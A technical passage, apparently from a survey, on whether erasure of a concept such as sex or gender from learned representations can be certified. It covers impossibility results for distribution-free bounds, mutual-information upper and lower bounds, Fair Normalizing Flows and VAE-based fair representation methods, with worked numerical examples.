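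This theorem covers only trained auditors, and it applies once the number of outputs is well above the number of samples, n. The lookup proof covers every possible procedure, so it needs well above n² outputs, enough that samples are unlikely to share one. For example, suppose there are a million equally likely outputs, each with a fixed label chosen by coin toss, and 10,000 samples. No auditor can do much better than guessing on new inputs. But about 50 pairs of samples will share an output, and the labels in each pair will agree. Under perfect erasure, 50 such agreements would have a probability of about one in 10¹⁵, so a simple check for repeats would expose the leak.

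Gitiaux and Rangwala also show by example that Shannon information cannot replace chi-squared information in their condition. The input is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the encoder returns the whole number i when the input lies between 1/(i + 1) and 1/i. Outputs 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities ½, 1/6 and 1/12, and so on. Because there are infinitely many outputs, the chi-squared information is infinite, but the Shannon information is only about 2.05 nats. As before, a coin toss assigns each output a label, so Z determines Y.

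An auditor can find a nonzero expected difference in this example by memorising the labels of the common outputs, so their conclusion that every auditor finds an expected difference of zero is too strong. After 10,000 samples, the outputs the auditor has not yet seen have a total probability of only about 0.9%. The example does work if the inputs can follow any distribution. With the same encoder and inputs spread evenly over a million of its intervals, the error is about 0.99 and the Shannon information is 13.8 nats, which is still finite. So a certifier who knows only that the Shannon information between X and Z is finite cannot tell whether 10,000 samples are enough.

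Finite chi-squared information is also sufficient if it stays below a fixed limit for every input distribution. A suitable auditor's error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Gitiaux and Rangwala keep the information below such a limit by adding Gaussian noise to the representation.

### Lower bounds fail only for large amounts of information

Distribution-free lower bounds have a limit too, but it hardly matters for erasure. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure whose output is a valid lower bound with probability at least 99%, whatever the distribution. They prove that, given N ≥ 50 samples from any distribution, its output is at most

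2 ln N + 5

with probability at least 96%. At N = 10,000 this is about 23 nats.

Their proof also relies on how rarely a sample contains repeats. Mutual information between discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one, so a lower bound on the information is also a lower bound on entropy. McAllester and Stratos take a distribution with very high entropy and replace its rare values with equally likely ones, whose number is a fixed multiple of N². A sample of size N will probably contain none of these values twice, before or after the replacement, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. But the replacement reduces the entropy to at most about 2 ln N plus a constant, and a valid lower bound cannot exceed that entropy.

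A binary concept has at most 0.693 nats of entropy, so a limit of 23 nats does not constrain it. The limit would start to matter for a concept with about 15 billion equally likely values. The limit is an obstacle in representation learning, where the mutual information between two views of an image or a sentence can be hundreds of bits. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the sample size must grow exponentially with the mutual information. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original paper on the MINE estimator, which had claimed accurate estimates from far fewer samples.

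Since I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), certifying that at most U nats remain is the same as certifying that H(Y|Z) is at least H(Y) − U. McAllester and Stratos's proof shows that N samples can certify at most roughly 2 ln N nats of ordinary entropy. The lookup proof shows that samples cannot certify any positive amount of entropy for a concept given a continuous representation. To see that a label is still uncertain once z is known, we would need several labels for the same z, and a continuous representation never gives us even two.

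### Bayes error and tests of independence

For a balanced concept, the best possible probe has an error rate of (1 − TV)/2, called the Bayes error. Hore and Barber's theorem therefore rules out any distribution-free proof that the Bayes error of a continuous representation is above zero.

Related older results in classification theory concern how quickly a method learns. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) recall that a classifier's error can approach the Bayes error arbitrarily slowly. For any learning rule and any rate of improvement, there is a distribution on which the rule repeatedly falls short of that rate. Gitiaux and Rangwala cite a textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi for the same point. This alone does not rule out estimating the Bayes error well without building a good classifier, but Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) show in *Lower Bounds for Bayes Error Estimation* that estimates of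 the Bayes error have no guaranteed rate of convergence either.

Estimates can still converge as the sample grows. Devroye, Györfi and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, credit Charles Stone with first pointing out that some regression methods approach the right answer for every distribution with finite variance. Such a method would eventually learn the labels on a list of 10 billion entries, and a million samples would already contain about 50 repeats. But a certificate has to be valid at the user's actual sample size, and a user who doesn't know how long the list is cannot tell whether that sample is large enough.

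A test that makes no assumptions can give evidence that Y and Z are dependent, but not that they are independent. A permutation test computes a measure of dependence, shuffles the labels many times, and checks whether the original value stands out from the shuffled ones. If it does, that is evidence of a leak, with a known probability of a false alarm. If it does not, the leak may be absent or just hard to detect. A certificate needs what Hore and Barber describe as equivalence testing, where the starting hypothesis is that the difference is large and the goal is to reject it. For a continuous representation, the lookup proof shows that a valid test of this kind rejects the hypothesis of a large leak at most 5% of the time, even when erasure is perfect.

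Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove a similar but distinct impossibility. It concerns a weaker goal of erasure, where Z may reveal someone's gender only as far as a third variable, such as salary, already does. Z and Y should then be independent given salary. If the third variable is continuous, any test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% detects a violation at most 5% of the time, whatever the violation is. So samples cannot prove that a *conditional* leak exists, while the lookup proof shows that they cannot prove that an ordinary leak is absent. Shah and Peters' theorem alone therefore does not imply that erasure is impossible to certify.

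Their result also depends on the third variable being continuous. When the variable has few values, as with the 28 occupations in the biographies, a tester can run an ordinary independence test within each occupation and combine the results.

### Smoothness is an assumption

We could exclude the lookup distribution by assuming that the probability that Y = 1 changes gradually as z moves. This assumption is reasonable because similar vectors usually come from similar people. Barber notes that the list construction can violate it, giving very different label probabilities to two points that are extremely close together, even if the original distribution is perfectly smooth.

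But no test on the samples can confirm that the distribution is smooth. Samples from the erased distribution, which is smooth, look like samples from the lookup distribution, which is not. A certificate that assumes smoothness should therefore state a numerical limit, such as the most that the probability of Y = 1 can change per unit of distance, and justify that limit with a reason that doesn't depend on the samples.

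The reason for limiting the rate of change must also apply to the particular coordinates used for Z. Dividing every coordinate by a million leaves the leakage unchanged, but the permitted rate of change must then be a million times larger. Calling a representation smooth without fixing its scale therefore gives no information about its leakage.

A vague assumption is not enough to compute an interval either. Lee and Barber summarise the standard results for estimating an average label. If the degree of smoothness β is known and Z has d dimensions, confidence intervals can shrink in proportion to

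n^(−β/(2β + d)).

If β is unknown, no method can achieve this in general. Even when β is known, the interval shrinks very slowly with sample size in high dimension. With β = 1 and the 50 dimensions that Saillenfest and Lemberger kept in their stronger erasure of the biographies, the exponent is −1/52, so halving the interval's length takes 2⁵² (about 4.5 quadrillion) times as many samples. Data that lie near a surface of much lower dimension would need fewer, but that is a further assumption.

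Smoothness is also harder to defend for vectors from an encoder trained for many rounds against a probe than for the original activations. Probes are good at finding dependence that varies gradually, so training an encoder to defeat them removes that dependence first and may leave rougher dependence behind. For example, the earlier encoder defeated a linear probe by turning a direct leak into XOR.

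### What a certificate can add

The lookup proof stops working if the certifier adds any one of the following:

- **A known density.** The designer of an encoder can make it draw Z at random from a density p(z|x) that they chose themselves. The certifier can then use the density's formula and does not have to learn it from samples. Knowing only the overall distribution of Z is not enough, as Wang and colleagues show.
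- **Noise.** After someone adds random noise to the vectors, nearby entries on the list overlap, and a vector no longer identifies its entry. Both Gitiaux and Rangwala and Hore and Barber obtain distribution-free guarantees for the noisy version, though not for the original vectors.
- **A finite representation.** If Z takes only a few values, each one comes up many times, and its labels show how uncertain the concept remains. For features with finitely many values, the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives distribution-free intervals for the average label that shrink to zero as the sample grows.
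- **A limited family of probes.** A table with 10 billion entries is not a linear classifier. A certificate that covers only linear probes, or some other stated family, does not have to rule the table out, but it gives no protection against anyone who has one.

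## Upper bounds that need a known conditional density

An encoder with a known density p(z|x) might compute a mean vector for each input X and then add Gaussian noise of a fixed size. The certifier still doesn't know the pooled density p(z), which averages p(z|x) over the whole population of inputs. A guess at p(z) is enough for an upper bound, because a wrong guess can only make the bound too high.

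### The rate bound

The mutual information I(X;Z) is the average of log( p(z|x)/p(z) ) over real pairs of input and representation. Let r(z) be any density that we can compute. Multiplying and dividing by r inside the logarithm gives

I(X;Z) = E[ KL( p(z|X) ‖ r(z) ) ] − KL( p(z) ‖ r(z) ).

The last term is a KL divergence, so it is never negative, and dropping it leaves

I(X;Z) ≤ E[ KL( p(z|X) ‖ r(z) ) ].

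Poole and colleagues call the right-hand side the rate, a term from the literature on generative models. It exceeds the mutual information by KL( p(z) ‖ r(z) ), which is zero when r is the pooled density. A bad choice of r overstates the leakage, which makes the certificate weaker but still valid, whereas a bad probe understates the leakage.

The same derivation works with the concept Y in place of X, if we know p(z|y). In the Gaussian example, Z has mean +1 or −1 and variance 1, and the true value of I(Y;Z) is 0.337 nats. If r is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v, both classes have the same divergence from it:

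KL = ½( 2/v − 1 + log v ).

Setting v = 1 gives a bound of 0.5 nats. Setting v = 2, the variance of the pooled distribution, gives ½ log 2, or 0.347 nats, which is 0.01 above the true value. No other Gaussian r does better. The remaining 0.01 arises because the pooled distribution has two overlapping humps and isn't Gaussian. Setting v = 10 gives 0.751 nats, which is valid but useless because I(Y;Z) can never exceed 0.693 nats.

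In the XOR example, let r give each of the four pairs of signs a probability of ¼. Once we know Y, only two pairs are possible, each with probability ½, so the divergence is log(½ ÷ ¼) = log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, the full amount that a linear probe misses.

Designers usually fit r to data, which is fine if they fix it before computing the bound on fresh samples. If they fitted r to those same samples, it could have a tall spike at each one, which would make log( p(z|x)/r(z) ) very small there, and the estimate could be far below the true rate.

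### The leave-one-out bound

A certifier can also avoid choosing r by building it from a batch of samples. Draw K pairs (x₁, z₁), …, (x_K, z_K), and for pair i let r be the average of the conditional densities that belong to the *other* inputs:

rᵢ(z) = 1/(K − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} p(z|xⱼ).

The leave-one-out bound is the average of log( p(zᵢ|xᵢ)/rᵢ(zᵢ) ) over the batch. Since rᵢ does not depend on pair i, the rate bound applies whatever the other inputs are. *CLOOB* (Fürst, Rumetshofer et al., 2021) gives another short proof. The average of rᵢ(z) over batches is p(z), and the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so log rᵢ(z) is on average at most log p(z). Subtracting log rᵢ(zᵢ) in place of log p(zᵢ) therefore gives a result that is, on average, at least the mutual information.

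If the denominator also includes pair i, it becomes (1/K)·Σⱼ p(zᵢ|xⱼ), and the upper bound becomes a lower bound. This lower bound is InfoNCE with the true density in place of a trained critic. Poole and colleagues point out that the two expressions together bound the mutual information from above and below without any learned distribution. For the Gaussian example, conditioning on Y, the two bounds are as follows:

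| Batch size K | InfoNCE, on average | True value | Leave-one-out, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.168 | 0.337 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.334 | 0.337 | 0.340 |

The estimate is an upper bound only on average, so a single batch can give a value below the true mutual information. With K = 2, the two examples belong to the same class half the time. Their conditional densities are then identical, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate for that batch is exactly zero. In the other half of the batches, the estimate averages 2 nats. A certifier who drew a single batch of two would have an even chance of reporting zero leakage when the truth is 0.337 nats. Larger batches help, and Poole and colleagues found in their Gaussian tests that the bound has large bias and variance when the batch is too small. But no batch size guarantees that the estimate from a single batch is an upper bound.

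The bound also depends on having the true density. Fürst and colleagues show that if a neural network supplies a score f(x,z) instead, the expression is no longer an upper bound in general. In the simplest case, the score is constant, so the ratio is always 1 and the result is zero, however much the representation leaks. Learned versions of CLUB have a similar problem. Losing the upper bound doesn't matter to Fürst and colleagues, who maximize the expression to train a model that matches images with captions.

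### From an average to a confidence statement

Turning the rate into a certificate takes one more step. Suppose p(z|x) and r are both Gaussian, so that the divergence for each input has an exact formula, and suppose every divergence lies between 0 and M nats. The certifier averages the divergence over N fresh inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true rate exceeds this average by more than

M·√( log 20 / (2N) )

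with probability at most 5%. For M = 1 and N = 10,000 this margin is 0.012 nats. That is already more than the 0.01 nats that limits probes to 57% accuracy, and shrinking the margin to 0.001 nats would take about 1.5 million inputs.

The limit M has to come from the design of the encoder, because samples cannot be used to determine it. If one input in a million has a divergence of a million nats, that input adds one nat to the rate, but a sample of 10,000 inputs misses it 99% of the time. The designer can rule this out by clipping the mean vectors. If the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate and r is a standard Gaussian, the divergence for an input with mean vector μ is |μ|²/2, so clipping every mean vector to a length of at most √2 guarantees M = 1.

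### Annealed importance sampling

For high-dimensional representations, the pooled density p(z) is the hard part to compute. Computing it for one vector z requires averaging p(z|x) over inputs, and only a tiny share of inputs could plausibly have produced that z. A random batch will probably contain none of them except the input that did produce it.

Annealed importance sampling searches for these inputs gradually. It starts from an input drawn from p(x) and moves it through T intermediate distributions, each of which favours inputs that make z likely slightly more than the last. It also accumulates a weight whose average is p(z). The logarithm of this weight underestimates log p(z) on average, for the same reason as before, which gives an upper bound on the mutual information. Running the procedure backwards from the input that produced z overestimates log p(z) on average, which gives a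 lower bound. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) introduced this two-way method for data simulated from a model, where the true starting point is available.

Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds*, apply it to mutual information. They prove that the distance between the upper and lower bounds on log p(z) is

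(1/T) × (the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the starting and final distributions),

if every move samples perfectly from its intermediate distribution. Doubling the number of steps therefore halves the gap. Adding more samples without annealing is much less efficient, because K samples can raise the lower bound by at most log K.

Their tests measure how much information a generated image carries about the random code that produced it. One generator made images of handwritten digits from 100 code variables. Starting from the known distribution of codes, they got a range of 13.82–114.01 nats with a million samples per image and no annealing. The lower figure is the logarithm of a million. Annealing with 500 steps narrowed the range to 25.86–27.55 nats, and 30,000 steps narrowed it to 26.47–26.52 nats.

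That is impressive for estimating 26 nats, but erasure needs far more precision. For a generator of small colour photographs, even 100,000 steps left a range from 480.26 to 488.07 nats, a width eleven times the entropy of a binary concept. A bound for a single vector is also loose if it must hold with high confidence. The weight is positive and averages p(z), so by Markov's inequality the chance that it exceeds 20 times p(z) is at most 5%. A 95% upper bound on −log p(z) from one run must therefore add log 20, or about 3 nats.

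The larger obstacle is that the method needs both the conditional density p(z|x) and the density p(x) of the inputs. The input density is available when X is a random code generated by a program, but not when X is a biography. Brekelmans and colleagues say their method cannot directly estimate the information between real data and an encoder's output, because the density of the data is unknown. They also note that all the bounds in their survey that don't need the conditional density are lower bounds.

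### Knowing p(z|y) and knowing only p(z|x)

So far we have treated the input X and the concept Y alike, but for erasure it matters a great deal which conditional density the certifier knows.

If the certifier knows p(z|y) for every class, it can estimate the mutual information directly and doesn't need a bound. The pooled density is p(z) = Σ p(y)p(z|y), and Bayes' rule gives the true posterior p(y|z) at any z. The certifier draws many representations, computes the entropy of the posterior at each, and subtracts the average from H(Y). For a binary concept, each of these entropies lies between 0 and 0.693 nats, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with no further assumption. Simulating a million draws takes little compute and gives a 95% upper limit less than 0.001 nats above the estimate.

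Knowing p(z|x) gives much less. The rate and leave-one-out bounds then limit I(X;Z), the information about everything in the input. If Z is computed from X alone, the data-processing inequality gives I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z), so the bound still covers the concept. But the two quantities differ by everything else that Z reveals:

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y),

where the last term is the information about the input that remains to be learned once we know the concept. Take a representation of biographies that reveals nothing about gender but identifies each person's occupation, out of 28 equally common ones independent of gender. It carries at least log 28, or 3.33 nats, about the input. Any valid bound on I(X;Z) is then almost five times the entropy of gender, and it certifies nothing.

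The designer also can't fix this by making I(X;Z) tiny. If the representation holds only 0.01 nats about the input, it holds at most 0.01 nats about occupation or any other task label that depends on the input alone, so it is safe but nearly useless. A better approach is to subtract a lower bound on I(X;Z|Y) from an upper bound on I(X;Z). This is valid, but slack in either bound loosens the certificate, and using InfoNCE within each class limits the subtracted term to at most log K.

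For a frozen deterministic network, p(z|x) puts all its probability on a single vector. The KL divergence from a single point to any density r is infinite, so the rate is infinite too. I(X;Z) is itself infinite if the inputs are continuous and the network's output varies continuously with them, because Z then reveals the input to unlimited precision. On a fixed list of 400,000 equally likely biographies, each with its own vector, I(X;Z) is log 400,000, or 12.9 nats. In both cases, I(Y;Z) may be anything from 0 to 0.693 nats. Most of the erasure methods described so far produce deterministic representations, so knowing p(z|x) doesn't help with them.

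### Fair Normalizing Flows

One deterministic system does obtain p(z|y), by working out how the encoder changes the density of each class. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, use two encoders, f₀ for one group and f₁ for the other, so an organisation has to know a person's group in order to encode their record. Each encoder is a normalizing flow, a neural network whose layers are all invertible and stretch or squeeze space by an amount that is easy to calculate. If p_a(x) is the density of the original records in group a, the density of their representations is

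log p(z|a) = log p_a( f_a⁻¹(z) ) + log | det ∂f_a⁻¹(z)/∂z |.

The determinant corrects for stretching. For example, an encoder that doubles a single number spreads the same probability over twice the length, which halves the density. An ordinary network may send many inputs to the same z, and finding and adding up their contributions is intractable.

Anyone who holds z and both encoders can compute two candidate records, one for each group, but doesn't know which one is real. Balunović and colleagues train the encoders to pair up records that are about equally likely in their own groups. They tested this on data about American communities, with race as the concept. In one cluster, before this training, the real communities had an average log-density of −4.3 and their counterparts −130.1, so the counterparts were far less likely. After it, the averages were −2.8 and −3.0.

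When the groups are weighted equally, the best possible probe picks the group with the higher density at z, and its accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. The erasure literature often uses this probe only in proofs, but here the certifier can write it down and run it because the conditional density is known.

Samples are now enough to complete the bound, because the certifier only has to measure how well one fixed rule performs. Balunović and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to account for sampling error. By their formula, 10,000 samples from each group give 95% confidence that the true TV is at most 0.03 above the measured value. This margin adds 1.5 percentage points to the accuracy limit.

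TV changes too abruptly to train on, so the encoders minimise the task error together with KL(P₀‖P₁) + KL(P₁‖P₀), where P₀ and P₁ are the two groups' distributions of representations. A quarter of the KL sum is an upper bound on TV². For a balanced concept it is also an upper bound on I(Y;Z), because the pooled distribution is an equal mixture of P₀ and P₁, so each group's divergence from it is at most half its divergence from the other group.

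Records made up of categories can be encoded without a neural network, by ranking the possible records by how common they are in each group and giving records of the same rank the same code. For example, the most common profile among women shares a code with the most common profile among men. Balunović and colleagues prove that no other one-to-one coding has a smaller TV. But this coding can pair people with very different task labels, so they also use a version that first splits the records by predicted label and then matches by rank within each part.

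They tested this version of the method on Adult, a set of American census records in which the task is to predict high income and the concept is sex. They compared it with LAFTR, MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting, three methods that train an encoder against an adversary. For the final attack, they used either a larger network than the one used in training or simple preprocessing of the vectors.

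| Method | Income accuracy | Adversary like the one in training | Different adversary | Stated limit for any adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | none |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | none |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.4% | not applicable | 59.6% | 61.1% |

In the most extreme case, MaxEnt-ARL, sex appeared perfectly erased when tested with the adversary used in training, but a different adversary predicted it correctly 85% of the time. Fair Normalizing Flows lost less than two percentage points of accuracy in predicting income. The adversary's accuracy came within two points of the stated limit, so the limit is not loose.

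It is still far from showing that sex has been erased. An accuracy of 61.1% corresponds to a TV of 0.22, and since one sex makes up about a third of the data, the inequality I(Y;Z) ≤ TV·H(Y) gives an upper bound of about 0.14 nats. Other datasets show similar limits. On health insurance records, with age over 60 as the concept, one encoder reduced TV from 0.99 to 0.31. Another reduced a classifier's demographic parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08, with a 3.9% drop in accuracy. On the community data, where race and the crime label are strongly related, reducing TV to 0.23 lowered task accuracy from 85% to 69%.

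### The guarantee rests on an estimated input density

The formula for p(z|a) is exact only if p_a(x) is exact, and in these experiments p_a(x) is a model fitted to data. The 61.1% limit is therefore proven for a population that follows the fitted model, and the real population may not follow it.

Balunović and colleagues prove a bound on the effect of errors in the estimated densities. If each group's estimated density is within a TV of ε/2 of the true density, the true TV between the groups' representations is at most ε above the calculated one. This holds because an invertible encoder preserves TV exactly, so encoding doesn't change the size of the error. An ε of 0.1 would raise the accuracy limit from 61.1% to 66.1%.

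They add that the exact constants are often intractable. For continuous records, samples alone cannot supply ε, by the lookup argument, because a lookup list has a total variation distance of 1 from every density. Some theorems bound the error for particular kinds of density in low dimensions, such as mixtures of Gaussians, but they assume that the data are of that kind. Categorical records are easier in principle, but the columns that Balunović and colleagues kept from Adult allow more than 300,000 combinations, and their training set had 24,129 records.

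Recent work on estimating mutual information separates the errors involved. Suppose we estimate both the class densities and the pooled density, calling them q(z|y) and q(z), and then average log( q(z|y)/q(z) ) over fresh real samples. The expected result is

I(Y;Z) + KL( p(z) ‖ q(z) ) − E[ KL( p(z|Y) ‖ q(z|Y) ) ].

*Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps* (2026) derives its guarantees from this difference between the two density errors, and treats the random error from averaging over a finite sample separately. If the class densities are exact, the last term is zero and the estimate reduces to the rate bound. Otherwise, the estimate can be above or below the true mutual information.

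For a discrete concept, the natural choice is to build q(z) by pooling the estimated class densities. The estimate is then too low on average, because pooling can only reduce a KL divergence, which makes the last term at least as large as the one before it. This is the behavior of a probe, and the estimated class densities are one, since they define a posterior for Y at each z. Similarly, the accuracy of the rule "pick the group with the higher estimated density" on real records gives only a lower bound on TV. On samples from the fitted model, the rule gives the exact TV between the fitted densities, which may differ from the TV between the true ones.

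Balunović and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units to attack each of their encoders, and the calculated limits held up. An attack that clearly exceeded a limit would have exposed a bad density estimate, so this result is some evidence that the estimates were good enough. But it has the same weakness as a failed probe, since a stronger attack might still have exceeded the limit.

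Balunović and colleagues also made the densities easier to estimate by dropping columns. They kept 6 of the 128 attributes in the community data, and three features of law-school applicants: test score, grades and the college they applied to. Task accuracy fell only slightly on most datasets, but by 4 points on the health records. A language model's activations have far more dimensions, and dropping most of them would defeat the purpose of releasing them.

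The guarantee is strongest when someone other than the certifier vouches for the input density. Balunović and colleagues suggest that regulators could set rules for how companies estimate densities, but they warn that the harms of poor density estimates are "still largely unexplored", particularly for high-dimensional data.

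## Stochastic encoders and KL penalties in fair representation learning

Someone designing a new encoder can make it sample Z at random, so that p(z|x) is known exactly. Researchers in fair representation learning build such encoders for organisations that release data without knowing what their customers will use it for. The representation should be useful for many tasks, but nobody should be able to recover a protected attribute such as sex or age from it. During training, the encoder learns how much noise to use, whereas other methods add a fixed amount to the activations of a finished network.

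Most of these encoders are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which consist of two networks. The encoder turns an input x into a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ for each coordinate of Z, then draws the coordinate from that Gaussian. The decoder tries to rebuild x from Z. Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss, −log q(x|z), and the KL divergence from p(z|x) to a fixed density r(z), called the prior. If the prior is a standard Gaussian, the divergence has an exact formula:

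KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) = ½ Σₖ ( μₖ² + σₖ² − 1 − log σₖ² ).

Its average over inputs is the rate, so anyone who trains a VAE is already computing an upper bound on I(X;Z).

### The divergence from a prior

Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, set out to make I(X;Z|Y) as large as possible while keeping I(Y;Z) below a limit that the user chooses. Their encoder may use the concept as well as the input, so its density is p(z|x,y). They reach their first bound in two steps:

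I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X,Y;Z)
≤ E[ KL( p(z|X,Y) ‖ r(z) ) ] = C₁.

The first step holds because Z says at least as much about X and Y together as about Y alone. The second is the rate bound. Everything in C₁ is computable, since the formula gives the divergence for each person and a sample gives the average. The difficulty is the slack:

C₁ − I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z|Y) + KL( p(z) ‖ r(z) ).

Song and colleagues want to maximise the first term on the right. In one experiment on the Adult census records, with sex as the concept, C₁ was 9.95 nats. That is more than 15 times the entropy of sex in these data, so it certifies nothing. They estimated the actual leakage at 0.08 nats.

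This estimate comes from a kernel density model of the representations, which makes it a kind of probe and therefore a lower bound on average. The reported numbers are also slightly inconsistent. C₁ must be at least I(X;Z|Y) + I(Y;Z), but the estimates of these terms sum to 9.94 + 0.08 = 10.02. The estimates are therefore off by at least 0.07 nats in total, nearly as much as the estimated leakage.

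Song and colleagues therefore add a tighter quantity. They train an adversary q(y|z) to predict the concept and compute

C₂ = E[ log q(Y|Z) − log p(Y) ].

If the average KL divergence from the true posterior p(y|z) to the adversary is at most ℓ, then I(Y;Z) ≤ C₂ + ℓ. We can compute C₂ but not ℓ, because ℓ is the gap between the adversary and the best possible probe. C₂ alone is the Barber–Agakov lower bound. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend C₁ to users who value a true guarantee over a useful representation.

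Their training method keeps C₁ below one limit and C₂ below another, raising the penalty on a constraint while the encoder violates it. Earlier methods fixed the penalties in advance, so users had to search for values that gave the fairness they wanted. One run of the new method kept more information about the input than a search over 25 fixed settings. In the Adult experiment above, the limits were 10 nats for C₁ and 0.1 for C₂, so any protection against leakage came from the adversary.

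### Posterior collapse

A user could instead require a small C₁. At C₁ = 0, every input has the same distribution r(z), and Z is pure noise. This is called posterior collapse because p(z|x), which the VAE literature calls the approximate posterior, equals the prior r(z).

Lowering C₁ starts to remove useful information well before C₁ reaches zero, because a limit on C₁ also limits how much information Z can carry about the task. On Adult, for example, any representation that reveals income exactly has a C₁ of at least 0.56 nats, the entropy of income.

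VAEs can also collapse when nobody asks for a small KL term. Suppose the encoder uses only x, and the decoder receives the concept as well as Z. The reconstruction loss is then at least H(X|Y,Z), and the rate is at least I(X;Z), so

rate + reconstruction loss ≥ I(X;Z) + H(X|Y,Z) = H(X|Y) + I(Y;Z).

The smallest possible value of the VAE objective is H(X|Y). A collapsed encoder reaches it if the decoder can model the inputs of each class without Z. Each nat of information that Z carries about the input adds at least one nat to the rate and removes at most one from the reconstruction loss, so an informative representation cannot lower the total. Song and colleagues note that, for this reason, the objective does not favor informative representations. If the KL term has a weight above 1, each nat adds more to the objective than it removes, and collapse is the best solution for a sufficiently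 flexible decoder.

Simple decoders help prevent collapse because they often treat the features of x as independent given Z. They can then model the correlation between, say, education and occupation only through Z.

### A bound with an unknown constant

The inequality above also limits leakage, if we move H(X|Y) to the other side. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, derive this bound as follows:

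I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|Y)
= I(X;Z) − H(X|Y) + H(X|Y,Z)
≤ I(X;Z) − H(X|Y) − E[ log q(X|Y,Z) ].

The first line requires Z to depend on X alone. The second line expands the conditional information as a difference of entropies. The third line replaces H(X|Y,Z) with the loss of a decoder q, which is at least as large. The rate then replaces I(X;Z).

This addresses the main weakness of C₁, because information unrelated to the concept raises the rate but lowers the reconstruction loss. The decoder also receives Y, so storing Y in Z does not lower the reconstruction loss.

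The rate and the decoder's loss are computable, but H(X|Y) is not. Because H(X|Y) depends only on the data and training cannot change it, Moyer and colleagues drop it and minimise the rest. They can therefore measure how much the bound has fallen without knowing its value. For example, a fall of 2 nats could take it from 2.01 to 0.01 or from 50 to 48.

The formula subtracts H(X|Y), which is unknown, so an upper bound requires a lower bound on H(X|Y). McAllester and Stratos's result rules this out for rich data, because no distribution-free method can certify much more than 20 nats of entropy from 30,000 samples, and a photograph has far more. Omitting H(X|Y) gives a valid upper bound when X is discrete, but that bound can never fall below H(X|Y). When X is continuous, the corresponding entropy can be negative, so omitting it may make the bound invalid.

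For the rate, Moyer and colleagues average the KL divergence between the Gaussians of pairs of inputs instead of using a fixed prior. This divergence has an exact formula and is on average at least I(X;Z), but the bound is loose. In the Gaussian example it gives 1 nat, the same as the leave-one-out bound with a batch of two, while the true value is 0.337 nats.

### A contrastive estimate instead of a decoder

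Gupta and colleagues start from the same identity but estimate I(X;Z|Y) without a decoder. They use InfoNCE within each class:

I(X;Z|Y) ≥ E[ log( e^f(Z,X,Y) / ( (1/M) Σⱼ e^f(zⱼ,X,Y) ) ) ].

Here f is a learned score for how well a representation matches an input, and z₁, …, z_M are representations of people from the same class, including Z itself. Such samples are easy to find because the concept usually has only a few values. The upper bound on leakage is the rate minus this estimate. Every term can be computed, so this bound has a numerical value, unlike Moyer and colleagues' bound.

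To compare the bounds, suppose the input X consists of the concept Y and an unrelated task label T, both fair random signs. The encoder ignores Y and returns Z = T + N, where N is standard normal noise, so the true mutual information between Z and Y is zero. Z carries 0.337 nats of information about T, as in the Gaussian example, and H(X|Y) is 0.693 nats.

| Bound on I(Y;Z), in nats | Prior with variance 1 | Prior with variance 2 |
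|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, C₁ | 0.500 | 0.347 |
| Moyer and colleagues, best decoder, entropy left out | 0.856 | 0.703 |
| Moyer and colleagues, best decoder, entropy known | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Gupta and colleagues, best score, M = 100 | 0.166 | 0.013 |

Subtraction removes most of the slack, but the choice of prior still matters. For a concept that has not leaked at all, the contrastive bound allows a probe accuracy of up to 78% with the usual standard Gaussian prior and up to 58% with the better prior. Song et al. and Gupta et al. both used fixed standard priors in their experiments and mention more flexible densities as an option.

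The example also favors the contrastive estimate because Z carries so little information. InfoNCE cannot exceed log M, which is 4.6 nats for M = 100. If Z carried 9.94 nats about the input beyond the concept, as Song and colleagues estimated for Adult, the bound could not fall below 5.3 nats. Removing that floor would require at least 20,000 people of the same class in each comparison.

In training, Gupta and colleagues found that they got better results by doubling the weight on the subtracted term. This objective is no longer an upper bound on leakage. Even with exact values it equals

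I(X;Z) − 2·I(X;Z|Y) = I(Y;Z) − I(X;Z|Y),

which can be negative while the concept leaks. A certifier can still compute the bound with the correct weight after training. (They should also use the standard KL formula. The one that Gupta and colleagues print has (μ + σ)² where μ² + σ² belongs, so with μ = −1 and σ = 1 it gives −0.5, which is impossible for a KL divergence.)

Gupta and colleagues also changed which information the encoder is trained to keep. If income and sex are related, maximising I(T;Z) for the task label T partly rewards the encoder for storing sex. They instead maximise I(T;Z|Y), which rewards only the information about T that Z adds to the concept Y. On Adult, this sharply reduced the difference between the groups with a small loss of accuracy, while the usual objective lost much more accuracy. The conditional objective can fail in XOR-like cases, where Z helps predict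 T only in combination with Y, because the user of Z may not have Y.

### Results against classifiers not used in training

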